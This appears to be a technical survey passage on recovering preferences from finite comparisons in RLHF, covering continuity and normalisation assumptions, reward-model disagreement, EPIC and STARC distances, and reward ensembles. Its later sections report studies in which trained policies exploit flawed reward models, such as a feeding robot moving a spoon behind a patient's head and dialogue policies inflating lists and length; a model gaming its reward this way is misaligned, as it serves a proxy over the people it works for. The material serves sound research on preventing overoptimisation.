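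They add that Bradley-Terry noise isn't always enough to identify utility. If the probability of choosing a response is its utility divided by the sum of the two utilities, the choices follow a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is the logarithm of utility. Choices don't determine the constant added to the reward on each prompt, so the utilities on each prompt are known only up to a multiplicative factor. Utilities of 1 and 2 on one prompt produce the same choices as 100 and 200, but the second improvement is worth a hundred times as much. The unknown constant is harmless only if the developer wants to maximise the average Bradley-Terry reward.

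Using willingness to pay also requires assumptions. Whitfill and Slocum assume that the value of an extra dollar doesn't depend on how much money one has, which is reasonable for small sums. To compare annotators, they divide each person's sums by the standard deviation of those sums. This makes the judgments of rich and poor annotators comparable, but it also removes real differences in how much people care. The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments were not very different, but those studies concerned goods that people might buy for themselves. An annotator who puts a price on a corrected answer to a stranger's medical question is guessing what it is worth to someone else.

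Annotators also can't put a price on an error they don't notice. Both methods fail if nobody notices the error, but if most annotators do, the average amount they would pay is still more robust than the choice frequency. For example, if 80% would pay 100 for the correct dose and 20% would pay 1 for the wrong one, the average is 79.8 in favour of the correct dose.

Less demanding kinds of data may be enough. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* proposes training on grades such as "slightly better" and "tied", and proves that finer grades reduce a measure of how easily a reward model can fit random noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also develops a framework for graded feedback. If annotators use the grades consistently across prompts, "much better" for the medical correction and "slightly better" for the change in style show that the correction matters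 more, but not how many changes in style it outweighs. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor using only a small number of numerical judgments. That number grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

Another possibility is to keep binary choices but ask about several prompts at once. The theorem applies only to comparisons within a prompt. An annotator who chooses between correcting the dose in one answer and improving the style of two others reveals how she weighs the prompts, even though her choice is purely ordinal. Whitfill and Slocum note that comparing two complete models, such as GPT-4o and Grok 3, might take an annotator weeks, but their annotators were able to compare models that differed on three prompts.

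## What can finitely many comparisons recover, and what does continuity add?

Most of the results so far assume unlimited comparisons. A real dataset covers finitely many responses. The argument for assuming continuity was that it lets us draw conclusions about responses the dataset doesn't cover.

### From some options to all of them

Suppose an annotator cares only about accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and has compared every pair of fractions on that scale. Without continuity, her answers imply nothing about any other level. She might prefer more accuracy in general but rank $\pi/4$, about 0.785, below everything else. Continuity rules this out. If she strictly preferred 0.5 to $\pi/4$, she would also have to prefer 0.5 to every fraction close enough to $\pi/4$, but she has already said she prefers those fractions to 0.5.

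In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers and colleagues prove in general that if two complete, transitive and continuous preferences on a connected set agree about every pair from a dense subset, they agree about every pair.

To see why, suppose first that one preference ranks $x$ strictly above $y$ and the other ranks $y$ strictly above $x$. Both rankings still hold when $x$ and $y$ change slightly, so the preferences also disagree on some pair from the dense subset, which contradicts the assumption.

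The other possibility is that one preference ranks $x$ strictly above $y$ while the other is indifferent. Because the set is connected, some options lie strictly between $x$ and $y$ under the first preference, and the dense subset contains two of them, $w$ and $z$, with $w$ strictly better than $z$. The second preference also ranks $w$ strictly above $z$. It can't reverse any strict ranking of the first, so it ranks $x$ at least as high as $w$, and $z$ at least as high as $y$. It therefore ranks $x$ strictly above $y$, which contradicts its indifference.

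The result can fail when the set of options is in two pieces. Let the options be the numbers in $[0,1]$ and $[2,3]$. One annotator always prefers the larger number. A second does the same, except that she is indifferent between 1 and 2. Both preferences are continuous, and the annotators give identical answers about any dense subset that leaves out 1 and 2.

### Continuous utilities that fit the data and are still wrong

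A dense subset of an interval is infinite, so nobody can finish comparing its members. Any finite number of comparisons leaves gaps between the options compared, and continuity barely constrains the utility's values inside those gaps.

Chambers and colleagues show in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* that collecting more data need not solve this problem. Suppose the annotator prefers more accuracy, and for $k = 2, 3, 4, \dots$ consider the utility

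$$u_k(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - kx & \text{if } x \le 1/k,\\[2pt] \dfrac{kx-1}{k-1} & \text{if } x > 1/k.\end{cases}$$

The function $u_k$ falls from 1 at zero accuracy to 0 at $1/k$, then rises to 1 at perfect accuracy. It ranks all accuracy levels above $1/k$ correctly. If the annotator has compared the levels 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, then $u_{20}$ fits all her choices. Comparing 0.01 with the others would refute $u_{20}$, but $u_{200}$ would still fit. For any finite dataset that doesn't include exactly zero accuracy, some $u_k$ fits all the comparisons.

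If we draw two levels at random, $u_k$ ranks them wrongly with probability $1/k$. So $u_{200}$ ranks about 99.5% of random pairs correctly and would do very well on an ordinary test. But it gives a completely inaccurate answer the same top score as a perfect one, so a policy trained to raise that score could end up producing either.

We also need the limit of these preferences as $k$ grows. Chambers and colleagues use a standard notion of convergence, in which two preferences are close if they rank similar pairs alike. In the limit, $x$ is at least as good as $y$ exactly when there are pairs $(x_k, y_k)$ approaching $(x,y)$ for which $u_k(x_k) \ge u_k(y_k)$. Zero accuracy always has the top score, so in the limit it is at least as good as every other level. But the level $1/k$ has the lowest score and approaches zero, so in the limit every other level is also at least as good as zero.

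The limit therefore ties zero accuracy with every other level, although the annotator considers it the worst. The limit is also not transitive, because it ties zero with both 0.2 and 0.8 but ranks 0.8 strictly above 0.2.

### Local strictness and closed classes

Forced choices create a separate difficulty. An annotator who is indifferent still has to pick a response, so indifference between all responses fits every possible dataset. Suppose instead that an annotator is indifferent only between accuracy levels above 0.5, but picks the higher one out of habit. Her choices are the same as those of someone who always prefers more accuracy. Both preferences are continuous, so assuming continuity doesn't rule out either one.

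Chambers and colleagues exclude such wide ties by requiring preferences to be *locally strict*. Whenever $x$ is at least as good as $y$, there are options $x'$ and $y'$, as close as we like to $x$ and $y$, such that $x'$ is strictly better than $y'$. An arbitrarily small change can therefore break any tie. "More is better" satisfies this condition. The annotator who stops caring above 0.5 violates it, because small changes to 0.7 and 0.8 leave her indifferent.

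If two different preferences are continuous and locally strict, any dense subset contains a pair that they rank strictly in opposite directions. Even a forced choice from that pair refutes one of them.

Each $u_k$ represents a locally strict preference, so the condition alone doesn't prevent the failure in the example. The limit violates the condition, because 0 and 0.5 are tied there and no small change to either makes the option near 0 strictly better. We therefore also need the class of candidate preferences to be *closed*, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The class of all locally strict preferences on $[0,1]$ isn't closed. Chambers and colleagues prove that, for any true preference and any growing set of comparisons, there are locally strict preferences that fit every answer yet converge to indifference between all options.

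Recovery succeeds for a closed class of continuous, locally strict preferences on a well-behaved option set. Suppose the comparisons eventually cover every pair from a dense subset of the options, and after each new answer we pick any preference in the class that fits all the answers so far. If such a preference always exists, our picks converge to the same limit whichever ones we choose.

The proof is short. Each new answer can only shrink the set of members that fit all the answers so far. These sets are closed and nested in a compact space, so at least one member belongs to all of them. If two members did, they would disagree strictly about some pair in the data, and the answer for that pair would have eliminated one of them.

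A second theorem allows for mistaken choices. The procedure now selects the member of the class that contradicts the fewest recorded choices. It converges in probability to the true preference if people choose the better option more than half the time, the random pairs cover the whole option set, and exact ties have probability zero. It doesn't require a known link function or transitive preferences. With annotators drawn at random, it could therefore recover a cyclic majority preference, provided the class contains it, although no reward function could represent that preference.

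The hard part is justifying a closed class. Chambers and colleagues show that it is enough to assume a weakened form of transitivity and a known direction of improvement, for example that more of every good is strictly better. Assuming that more is better excludes every $u_k$, since they all fall before they rise. Another suitable class consists of all expected-utility preferences over lotteries on finitely many outcomes, except complete indifference.

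The theorem doesn't fit RLHF data well. It requires comparisons between all pairs from a dense subset, but annotators never compare responses to different prompts. If we measure the distance between texts in word edits, no preference is locally strict, because a small enough neighbourhood of a text contains only that text, and no text is strictly better than itself. The conditions make more sense for lotteries over responses.

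### A Lipschitz bound needs a fixed scale

The utilities $u_k$ become steeper as $k$ grows, so a Lipschitz bound of 10 excludes every utility after $u_{10}$, but it doesn't exclude their rankings. As with the steep function earlier, we can rescale them, since dividing $u_k$ by $k$ keeps its ranking and makes it 1-Lipschitz. Similarly, when engineers limit the slope of a reward network, they don't restrict its rankings if the network can shrink all its scores.

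Fixing the lowest utility at 0 and the highest at 1 prevents us from dividing by $k$ in this example, but it still doesn't guarantee recovery. Suppose a utility makes almost its whole climb from 0 to 1 over levels above one half and has tiny ripples below that. At the levels people have compared, its values are in the correct order, but between any two neighbouring levels below one half it rises to a common peak and falls back to 0. As the comparisons become denser, the ripples can become low enough that the slope never exceeds 10. In the limit, all levels below one half are tied, because there is a peak and a trough arbitrarily near each of them.

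Chambers and colleagues avoid both problems with a two-sided bound. When one attribute increases from $s$ to $t$ and the others stay the same, utility must increase by at least $\ell(t-s)$ and at most $L(t-s)$, where $\ell$ and $L$ are fixed positive numbers. The lower bound excludes ripples and stops us from dividing by an ever larger $k$. It also ensures that the limiting preference is transitive, which continuity and monotonicity alone do not.

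This assumption is much stronger than continuity because it restricts the trade-offs a person may make. With $\ell = 1$ and $L = 10$, an annotator would never give up more than ten units of brevity for one unit of accuracy. If one of the attributes were the probability of a safe response, the same bounds would exclude a developer who gives safety a weight of 1,000, as well as one who gives it absolute priority.

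### The Wald normalisation

*Recovering Utility* takes a different approach to the scale. The *Wald utility* of an option $x$ is the number $u(x)$ for which

$$x \sim (u(x), u(x), \dots, u(x)).$$

This is the yardstick method from earlier, with one unit of each attribute in the yardstick. If an annotator ranks answers by accuracy times brevity, an answer with accuracy 0.8 and brevity 0.2 is as good to her as one with 0.4 of each, so its Wald utility is 0.4. An answer with accuracy $a$ and brevity $b$ has Wald utility $\sqrt{ab}$ for her.

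We can't rescale this utility, because an answer with 0.4 of each attribute must have utility 0.4. A Lipschitz bound on the utility therefore restricts the preference itself. The function $\sqrt{ab}$ becomes arbitrarily steep where one attribute approaches zero and the other doesn't, so no Lipschitz bound holds on the whole square. If both attributes are at least 0.1, a bound of 1.6 is enough.

Chambers and colleagues consider a class of preferences whose Wald utilities share one Lipschitz bound, on options with $d$ attributes. We draw pairs at random, and for every pair that isn't tied, the person picks the better option with at least some fixed probability above one half. We then choose the utility in the class that agrees with the largest number of choices. This estimate $u_n$ converges in probability to the true Wald utility $u^*$. The theorem also gives an error bound, which holds with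 probability at least $1-\delta$ after $n$ comparisons:

$$\rho(u_n, u^*) \le C\left(K\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)^{1/d}.$$

We can take $\rho$ to be the largest difference between the two utilities at any option. The constants $C$ and $K$ don't depend on the sample size. $V$ is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of pairs for which its members can produce every possible pattern of choices.

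Both terms in the brackets shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/(2d)}$. To halve the bound, we need $4^d$ times as much data, which is 16 times as much with two attributes and about a million times as much with ten.

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because the proof supports only a weaker bound with $1/(2d)$ in place of $1/d$. If two utilities differ by $\Delta$ at some option, the proof finds pairs that they rank in opposite order. One member of each pair lies in a small ball around that option, and the other in a small box around the line where all attributes are equal. Each region has volume of order $\Delta^d$, so a random pair has one member in each with probability of order $\Delta^{2d}$. With the exponent $1/(2d)$, halving the bound takes 256 times the data for two attributes and about a trillion times for ten.

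These guarantees are for the worst case, and real errors may shrink faster. The theorem also requires a finite $V$, but with two or more attributes, the class of all preferences with a Wald bound of 1 has infinite VC dimension. To see this, start from the average of the attributes and pick any number of pairs whose members have equal averages and lie away from each other and from the diagonal. Adding a tiny bump at one member of each pair can produce any pattern of choices, and the bumps can be low enough to respect the bound. The estimate still converges for this class, but the theorem gives no rate.

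Bradley-Terry choices don't meet the theorem's conditions either. On a continuous scale some options are almost tied, and Bradley-Terry annotators split nearly evenly between them, so across all pairs their chance of choosing the better option has no lower bound above one half. The earlier convergence theorem for preferences does allow such choices.

A Wald utility also requires attributes that people always want more of. Money has this property, which is why Chambers and colleagues emphasise choices with monetary payoffs. The 4,096 numbers that represent a text inside LLaMA 7B lack this property, and even if they had it, halving the bound as stated would take $4^{4096}$ times as much data, a factor with 2,467 digits.

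Structural assumptions can help far more than a bound on steepness. Suppose an annotator has expected-utility preferences over lotteries on the hedged, bare and outdated answers about South Africa's president, and ranks the answers in that order. Only her break-even probability for the bare answer is unknown. If she never makes mistakes, we can offer her the bare answer against an even gamble between the other two, then adjust the gamble according to her reply. Each choice halves the remaining range, so ten choices locate the probability within an interval of about 0.001, and twenty within about a millionth. Continuity guarantees that a break-even probability exists, and independence makes that number sufficient for every other lottery.

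### When the preference converges but the utility does not

The sequence $x$, $x/2$, $x/3$ showed earlier that utilities can drift towards a constant while the preference stays the same. Chambers and colleagues give an example where this happens even though the utilities are normalised. Take the utilities 1, 0 and −1 for the hedged, bare and outdated answers. For each $k$, divide them by $k$ and add the positive constant that makes the squares of the three results sum to 1. The resulting utilities are about 0.67, 0.57 and 0.47 for $k = 10$, and about 0.587, 0.577 and 0.567 for $k = 100$.

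Every set of utilities in this sequence represents the same preference over lotteries, which places the bare answer halfway between the other two. In the limit, all three utilities are 0.577, which represents complete indifference. If a developer used these utilities as rewards and kept $\beta$ fixed, the trained policy would move closer to the reference model as the sequence progressed.

Unlike fixing the sum of squares, fixing the best and worst utilities keeps the three utilities apart. For lotteries over monetary payoffs, Chambers and colleagues prove that fixing the utility of the worst payoff at 0 and the best at 1 is enough for expected utilities to converge whenever the preferences do. The utility of a payoff is then its break-even probability. If the preferences converge, a limit of ties is also a tie, so a payoff's estimated break-even probabilities must converge to the true one.

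Mas-Colell's theorem covers a much larger class of preferences. The utility function it provides, $U(\succsim, x)$, is *jointly continuous*, meaning that small changes to the preference and the option together produce only a small change in the utility. So if our estimated preferences converge to the true preference and we always report $U$, the utilities also converge, uniformly on every compact set of options.

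However, the theorem doesn't determine a meaningful scale, since $U^3$ has all the same properties as $U$. For lotteries, neither function need be an expected utility. Joint continuity removes the drift caused by choosing a new scale for each batch of data, but it doesn't provide the cardinal information needed to average rewards in RLHF.

### Can finite data refute continuity?

If continuity matters this much, we would like to test it. Measurement theorists, who study when numbers can represent observations, have long asked whether such assumptions can be tested. Fagot, Adams and Robinson (1970) made the question a subject in its own right in *On the empirical status of axioms in theories of fundamental measurement*, and Adams later pursued it for theories of subjective probability in *On the Empirical Status of Measurement Axioms*.

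No finite dataset can refute continuity taken on its own. If some ranking fits an annotator's answers about a list of accuracy levels, the straight-line construction from earlier gives a continuous ranking that also fits. A discontinuous ranking fits too, because we can add an exception at a level nobody asked about. If the answers are cyclic, no ranking fits them, but that would count against transitivity.

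Debreu's result on choice probabilities uses a form of continuity called solvability, which is just as hard to refute. Solvability requires that, for each intermediate probability, there is an option that would be chosen with that probability. If we test a hundred accuracy levels and none gives the probability we need, a level between two of them may still do so. Some measurement theorists nevertheless prefer to assume solvability explicitly, because it makes clear which options must exist.

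One reply is that continuity can have testable consequences when we combine it with other assumptions. Suppose accuracy, brevity and safety all vary continuously and all matter to an annotator. Suppose also that when two answers share the same level of some attributes, changing the shared levels never changes which answer she prefers. Debreu proved in 1960 that a continuous preference of this kind has an additive utility, $f(\text{accuracy}) + g(\text{brevity}) + h(\text{safety})$. Now imagine that, with safety held fixed, she makes these choices:

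| She prefers | to |
|---|---|
| low accuracy, medium brevity | medium accuracy, low brevity |
| medium accuracy, high brevity | high accuracy, medium brevity |
| high accuracy, low brevity | low accuracy, high brevity |

No additive utility fits all three choices. The first choice implies that going from low to medium is worth more for brevity than for accuracy, and the second implies the same for going from medium to high. Together they imply that going from low to high is worth more for brevity, which the third choice contradicts.

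Without continuity, these choices are possible. She might put safety first and, among equally safe answers, combine accuracy and brevity in a way that isn't additive. Her preference would be complete and transitive, and shared levels would never matter. So three choices can show that continuity and the other assumptions don't all hold, but not which one is wrong. Someone who wants to keep continuity can conclude that the shared levels do matter to her.

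Additivity also strengthens what continuity implies about the utility function. A continuous preference normally has discontinuous utilities as well as continuous ones. But Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, proves that an additive utility for a continuous preference must itself be continuous if each attribute varies over a connected set and a nontriviality condition holds. Suppose an annotator ranks answers by accuracy plus brevity, and we add 1 to the accuracy term whenever accuracy is at least 0.5. This jump would not change a ranking by accuracy alone, but it reverses some preferences here. An answer with accuracy 0.5 and brevity 0.1 rises from 0.6 to 1.6, so it now beats one with accuracy 0.49 and brevity 0.9, which scores 1.39.

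Another reply is to test a specific bound. Continuity requires only that some small enough change preserves a strict preference, without specifying how small. A Lipschitz bound on a fixed scale is easier to refute. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the earlier bound of 0.5 per word implies that at most 73% of annotators would choose the bare answer over the outdated one. If 95 out of 100 chose it, we would have to give up the bound, the distance measure or the Bradley-Terry model.

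I think this test is more useful to a developer, who needs to know how large a trade-off a person would accept. Suppose someone claims to weight safety at most 1,000 times as heavily as helpfulness. She should then accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of failure for a full gain in helpfulness, and refusing would disprove her claim. If she instead claims that safety always comes first, accepting any extra risk for more helpfulness would disprove that claim, but as we saw, no list of refusals could prove it.

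## Do reward models fitted to the same comparisons agree on new responses?

Many reward functions fit the same finite set of comparisons, and a training run returns only one. The result can depend on the language model from which training starts and on the random seed, which sets some of the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. To measure these effects, researchers fit several reward models to the same comparisons and score new responses with all of them.

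### Remove the constant for each prompt first

Suppose reward model A scores our three answers about South Africa's president 3, 2 and 1, and scores three answers to a second prompt the same way. Reward model B gives the same scores on the first prompt but 13, 12 and 11 on the second. The correlation between the two models' scores across all six answers is only 0.16. Yet the models predict the same choices and lead to the same policy, because their scores differ only by a constant on the second prompt. If we subtract each prompt's average from its scores, both models give 1, 0 and −1 on both prompts, and the correlation is 1.

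*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and compared their scores for identical responses. The average variance across models was above 4 on each of four sets of test prompts. Some of this variance could come from added constants that don't affect which response a model prefers, so the paper also examined the variance of the gap between the accepted and rejected responses' scores.

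The constants also matter when developers combine several reward models into an *ensemble*. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points higher than another's, the minimum of the two usually comes from the lower-scoring model, and the other then has no influence. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair. For a prompt with two responses, this centres the rewards on zero without constraining the difference between them.

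After removing the constants, we can compare the models' rankings if the developer plans to use best-of-n sampling, or their reward gaps on a common scale if she plans to use the KL-regularised objective.

### Twenty-five reward models with similar accuracy

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned every copy five times on the same human preferences, using different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

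The largest models were right on 71.4% of held-out summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and on 69.2% of dialogue comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Similar accuracy doesn't imply agreement, because two models that are each right on 71.4% of pairs could still rank as many as 57% of the pairs in opposite orders.

The next test was best-of-n sampling. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same response.

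| Choice | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 summaries | 57% | 40% |
| Best of 64 summaries | 43% | 26% |
| Best of 16 dialogue replies | 55% | 44% |
| Best of 32 dialogue replies | 47% | 35% |

These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because the top two of 64 summaries may be almost equally good. Scoring the chosen summary with other reward models is more informative. The summary that a reward model scored highest out of 64 beat a random one by 2.21 points on that model's own scores, by 1.96 on the scores of models with the same pretraining, and by 1.68 on the scores of models with different pretraining. Some shrinkage is unavoidable, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. But the extra shrinkage with different pretraining shows that models with the same pretraining share some of their errors. The gap did not disappear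 in larger models.

As RLHF training progressed, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries became less correlated, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

### Newer models and different starting points

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model five times, each with a different seed, and tested it on the benchmark from *RewardBench 2* (2025). The overall score varied by about 0.011 across seeds, but the score on the part that tests subtle differences between responses varied by 0.072.

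The choice of base model has a more systematic effect. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings, then used them to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The researchers found the same pattern across 54 prompts in ten leading reward models from other developers.

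More preference data narrowed the gap, but roughly 100,000 pairs or more were needed to mitigate it. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. In another developer's models, a gap remained after more than 630,000 pairs, but that developer had used a training method designed to preserve the base model's abilities.

One-word answers are an extreme test because preference datasets consist mostly of longer responses. With ordinary responses, *RewardBench 2* found that reward models tend only slightly to favour text from their own base model, though this persisted when the researchers separated models by training data.

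By contrast, *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found that reward models had similar preferences even when the base models they were trained from had different ones. It measured how often a model prefers one prefix to another when the response stays the same. The measurements differed, since the base models had to choose between options labelled 1 and 2, while the reward models gave scores. The results are compatible with those of Christian and colleagues if training overrides the base model's influence only on features that the preference data cover well. The reward models may then agree because they have all learned the same bias from the data.

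### The EPIC distance

When a reward function scores every step, subtracting a constant for each prompt is not enough, because potential shaping can change the scores without changing the best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, developed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, to deal with this. It first replaces each reward with

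$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are two states and an action drawn independently at random. If shaping raises the potential of $s$ by 1, the reward for leaving $s$ falls by 1. The average reward for leaving $s$ also falls by 1, and the formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The other terms remove the potential of $s'$ and any overall constant.

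The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. EPIC therefore treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling.

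For single responses, we can treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. The first step then subtracts the prompt's average reward, as in our example. The rewards (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) are a distance of 0.25 apart, although they rank the three responses identically.

The EPIC distance depends on how we define the states. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that if the reward depends only on the resulting state, EPIC is the correlation-based distance between the raw rewards. If we defined the resulting state as the prompt and response together, the constants would count as disagreement, and the distance between models A and B would be 0.65 instead of 0.

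### The STARC distances

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also take account of how the environment responds to actions. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Standardise.** One option is to replace each reward with $\mathbb{E}[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')]$. Here $S'$ is the random next state, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under some fixed policy $\pi$.
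2. **Normalise.** Divide the result by its overall size, such as the square root of the sum of its squares, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. **Measure.** Compute an ordinary distance between the two results.

STARC ignores potential shaping, positive scaling, and any change that keeps the expected reward of each action the same. In the earlier example of an action with two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 4 and 0 are equivalent to rewards of 2 and 2 under STARC but not under EPIC. The STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way in the given environment.

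For example, suppose that the reward depends mostly on a random next state that the agent can't influence, and only slightly on its actions. Two rewards that value the actions in opposite ways but are otherwise identical are almost perfectly correlated, so their EPIC distance is close to zero, even though the best policy for one is the worst for the other. After STARC averages over the random next state, the two rewards are opposites.

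Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives an upper and a lower bound on the worst loss from optimising the wrong reward, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies. They also compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, and found that the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a version of STARC and 0.778 for EPIC.

EPIC doesn't depend on one environment's transitions, which helps if the agent may later work in a different one. STARC can also be hard to estimate. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90, although the true distance is zero. The estimates for the other rewards were still in the expected order, from 1.26 for a similar reward to 1.71 for the exact opposite.

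### Accurate rewards that produce bad policies

Any such distance also depends on which inputs we measure it on. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons generated from a known true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

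| Task | Held-out accuracy of learned reward | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. The learned reward increased as the spoon moved in that direction and kept increasing after it passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. On the recorded trajectories, this reward was almost indistinguishable from a reward for getting close to the mouth.

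Which of two reward models is closer to the true reward under EPIC can depend on the states used to compute the distance. In the feeding task, a model trained on noisy labels was closer than one trained on perfect labels on states from the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further away on states from policy training (0.164 against 0.130). These differences are small, but a larger reward model was also closer than a smaller one on the training data (0.210 against 0.233) and further away during policy training (0.707 against 0.598). So a small distance on familiar responses doesn't guarantee a small distance on the responses a trained policy will produce.

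### Four possible causes

When reward models disagree with each other or with the truth, developers need to know why. Different experiments point to different causes:

| Cause | Informative experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Too few labels | Add labels for the same pairs | The models converge on those pairs |
| Responses the data never covered | Compare responses of the disputed kind | These comparisons help, while more labels on the old pairs don't |
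| Wrong model of the annotators | Generate labels from a known reward and the assumed choice model | The error disappears |
| Optimisation accident | Train longer or restart on the same data | Runs that fitted the data poorly catch up, and the disagreement shrinks |

Two reward models trained with different seeds may disagree because optimisation failed and one of them didn't fit the data, or because both fitted the data equally well but learned different rewards. Changing only the seed therefore doesn't isolate optimisation failures, but comparing the runs' training losses can help tell the two cases apart.

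Tien and colleagues generated perfect labels from a known reward, so a wrong model of the annotators can't explain the bad policies. The learned rewards had high held-out accuracy, which makes a shortage of labels unlikely. They also scored the bad policies trained on them above the policies trained on the true reward, so policy training had not simply failed. That leaves poor coverage as the most plausible cause. In another task, with a simulated running robot, the reward learned from the largest dataset scored the good policy above the bad one (816 against 191), so the fault there lay mainly in policy training.

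Coverage depends on both which trajectories people compare and what the reward model can observe. When Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the reward model, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, although a policy trained on the true reward with the same information hidden succeeded 99% of the time.

The experiments with human labels are harder to interpret. Eisenstein and colleagues did not vary the amount of preference data, so their results don't show whether reward models disagree because of too few labels or poor coverage. Christian and colleagues did vary it, but each added pair can introduce new responses as well as another label. An experiment that kept the pairs fixed and collected more labels for each would separate the effect of more labels from that of better coverage.

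### Is disagreement a useful warning?

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can penalise responses on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with ensembles of five models that had the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds. The models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and served as the true reward. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty for variance.

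In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the true reward by about 30% over single models, and by about 75% with a quarter of the labels reversed. With these noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimisation, in which the true reward eventually falls as the learned one rises. Taking the lowest reward in the ensemble, or penalising variance among its members, prevented this. In reinforcement learning, these two methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced performance.

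Later researchers looked for ensembles that need fewer computing resources. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three output layers did about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes another approach, averaging the parameters of several models.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached a less optimistic conclusion. Summaries chosen from 64 candidates by a single large reward model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of models that had different fine-tuning seeds, and to 90.0% with an ensemble that had different pretraining seeds. But after reinforcement learning with the pretraining-seed ensemble, about half of the dialogue replies contained lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the human data. Summaries became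 twice as long. The ensemble's members largely shared these errors, so their disagreement did not reveal the errors.

Suppose, for example, that the reward is $w_1$ times accuracy plus $w_2$ times length, and that in every training pair one response is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other. If annotators choose that response 73% of the time, the data determine that $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ but don't determine either weight. Ordinary gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, so if both start at zero, both end at 0.5, whatever the order of the examples. Five such models would agree that a unit of length is worth 0.5, even if annotators cared only about accuracy. If the models started with different values of $w_1 - w_2$, those differences would remain after training, so their disagreement about length depends entirely on how much those starting values vary.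 This may be why different pretraining makes an ensemble more useful.

Reward models trained on the same data can also make the same errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models trained on the same dataset relied too heavily on superficial features that were more common in preferred responses. Gleave and colleagues had suggested grouping reward models by distance and treating larger groups as more likely to be correct, because several methods had reached similar results. That inference is weak when the models share data or pretraining. The same problem affects evaluation. Eisenstein and colleagues measured less reward hacking when they judged policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences than when they used a separate language model.

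Disagreement between reward models is thus a good reason to collect more comparisons, but agreement doesn't justify stopping. Developers can also check how far the policy has moved from the data, as Eisenstein and colleagues did by counting lists and measuring response length. Turning such a check into a training penalty is harder. When Tien and colleagues penalised their robots for leaving the training distribution, performance got worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well as the reward.

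## Can continuity be enforced in a reward model?

Requiring continuity doesn't narrow the choice among reward models that fit the same comparisons but score new responses differently. Every reward function on texts is continuous, and standard networks are continuous in their input vectors however they are trained. A developer who wants similar responses to get similar scores can instead enforce a Lipschitz bound, but must first choose how to measure the distance between two responses, and that choice largely determines which rewards the bound excludes.

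### Every reward function on texts is continuous

If we measure the distance between texts in word edits, every reward function is continuous, because different texts are always at least one edit apart. Even a function that gives 1,000 to texts with an even number of letters and −1,000 to all others is continuous.

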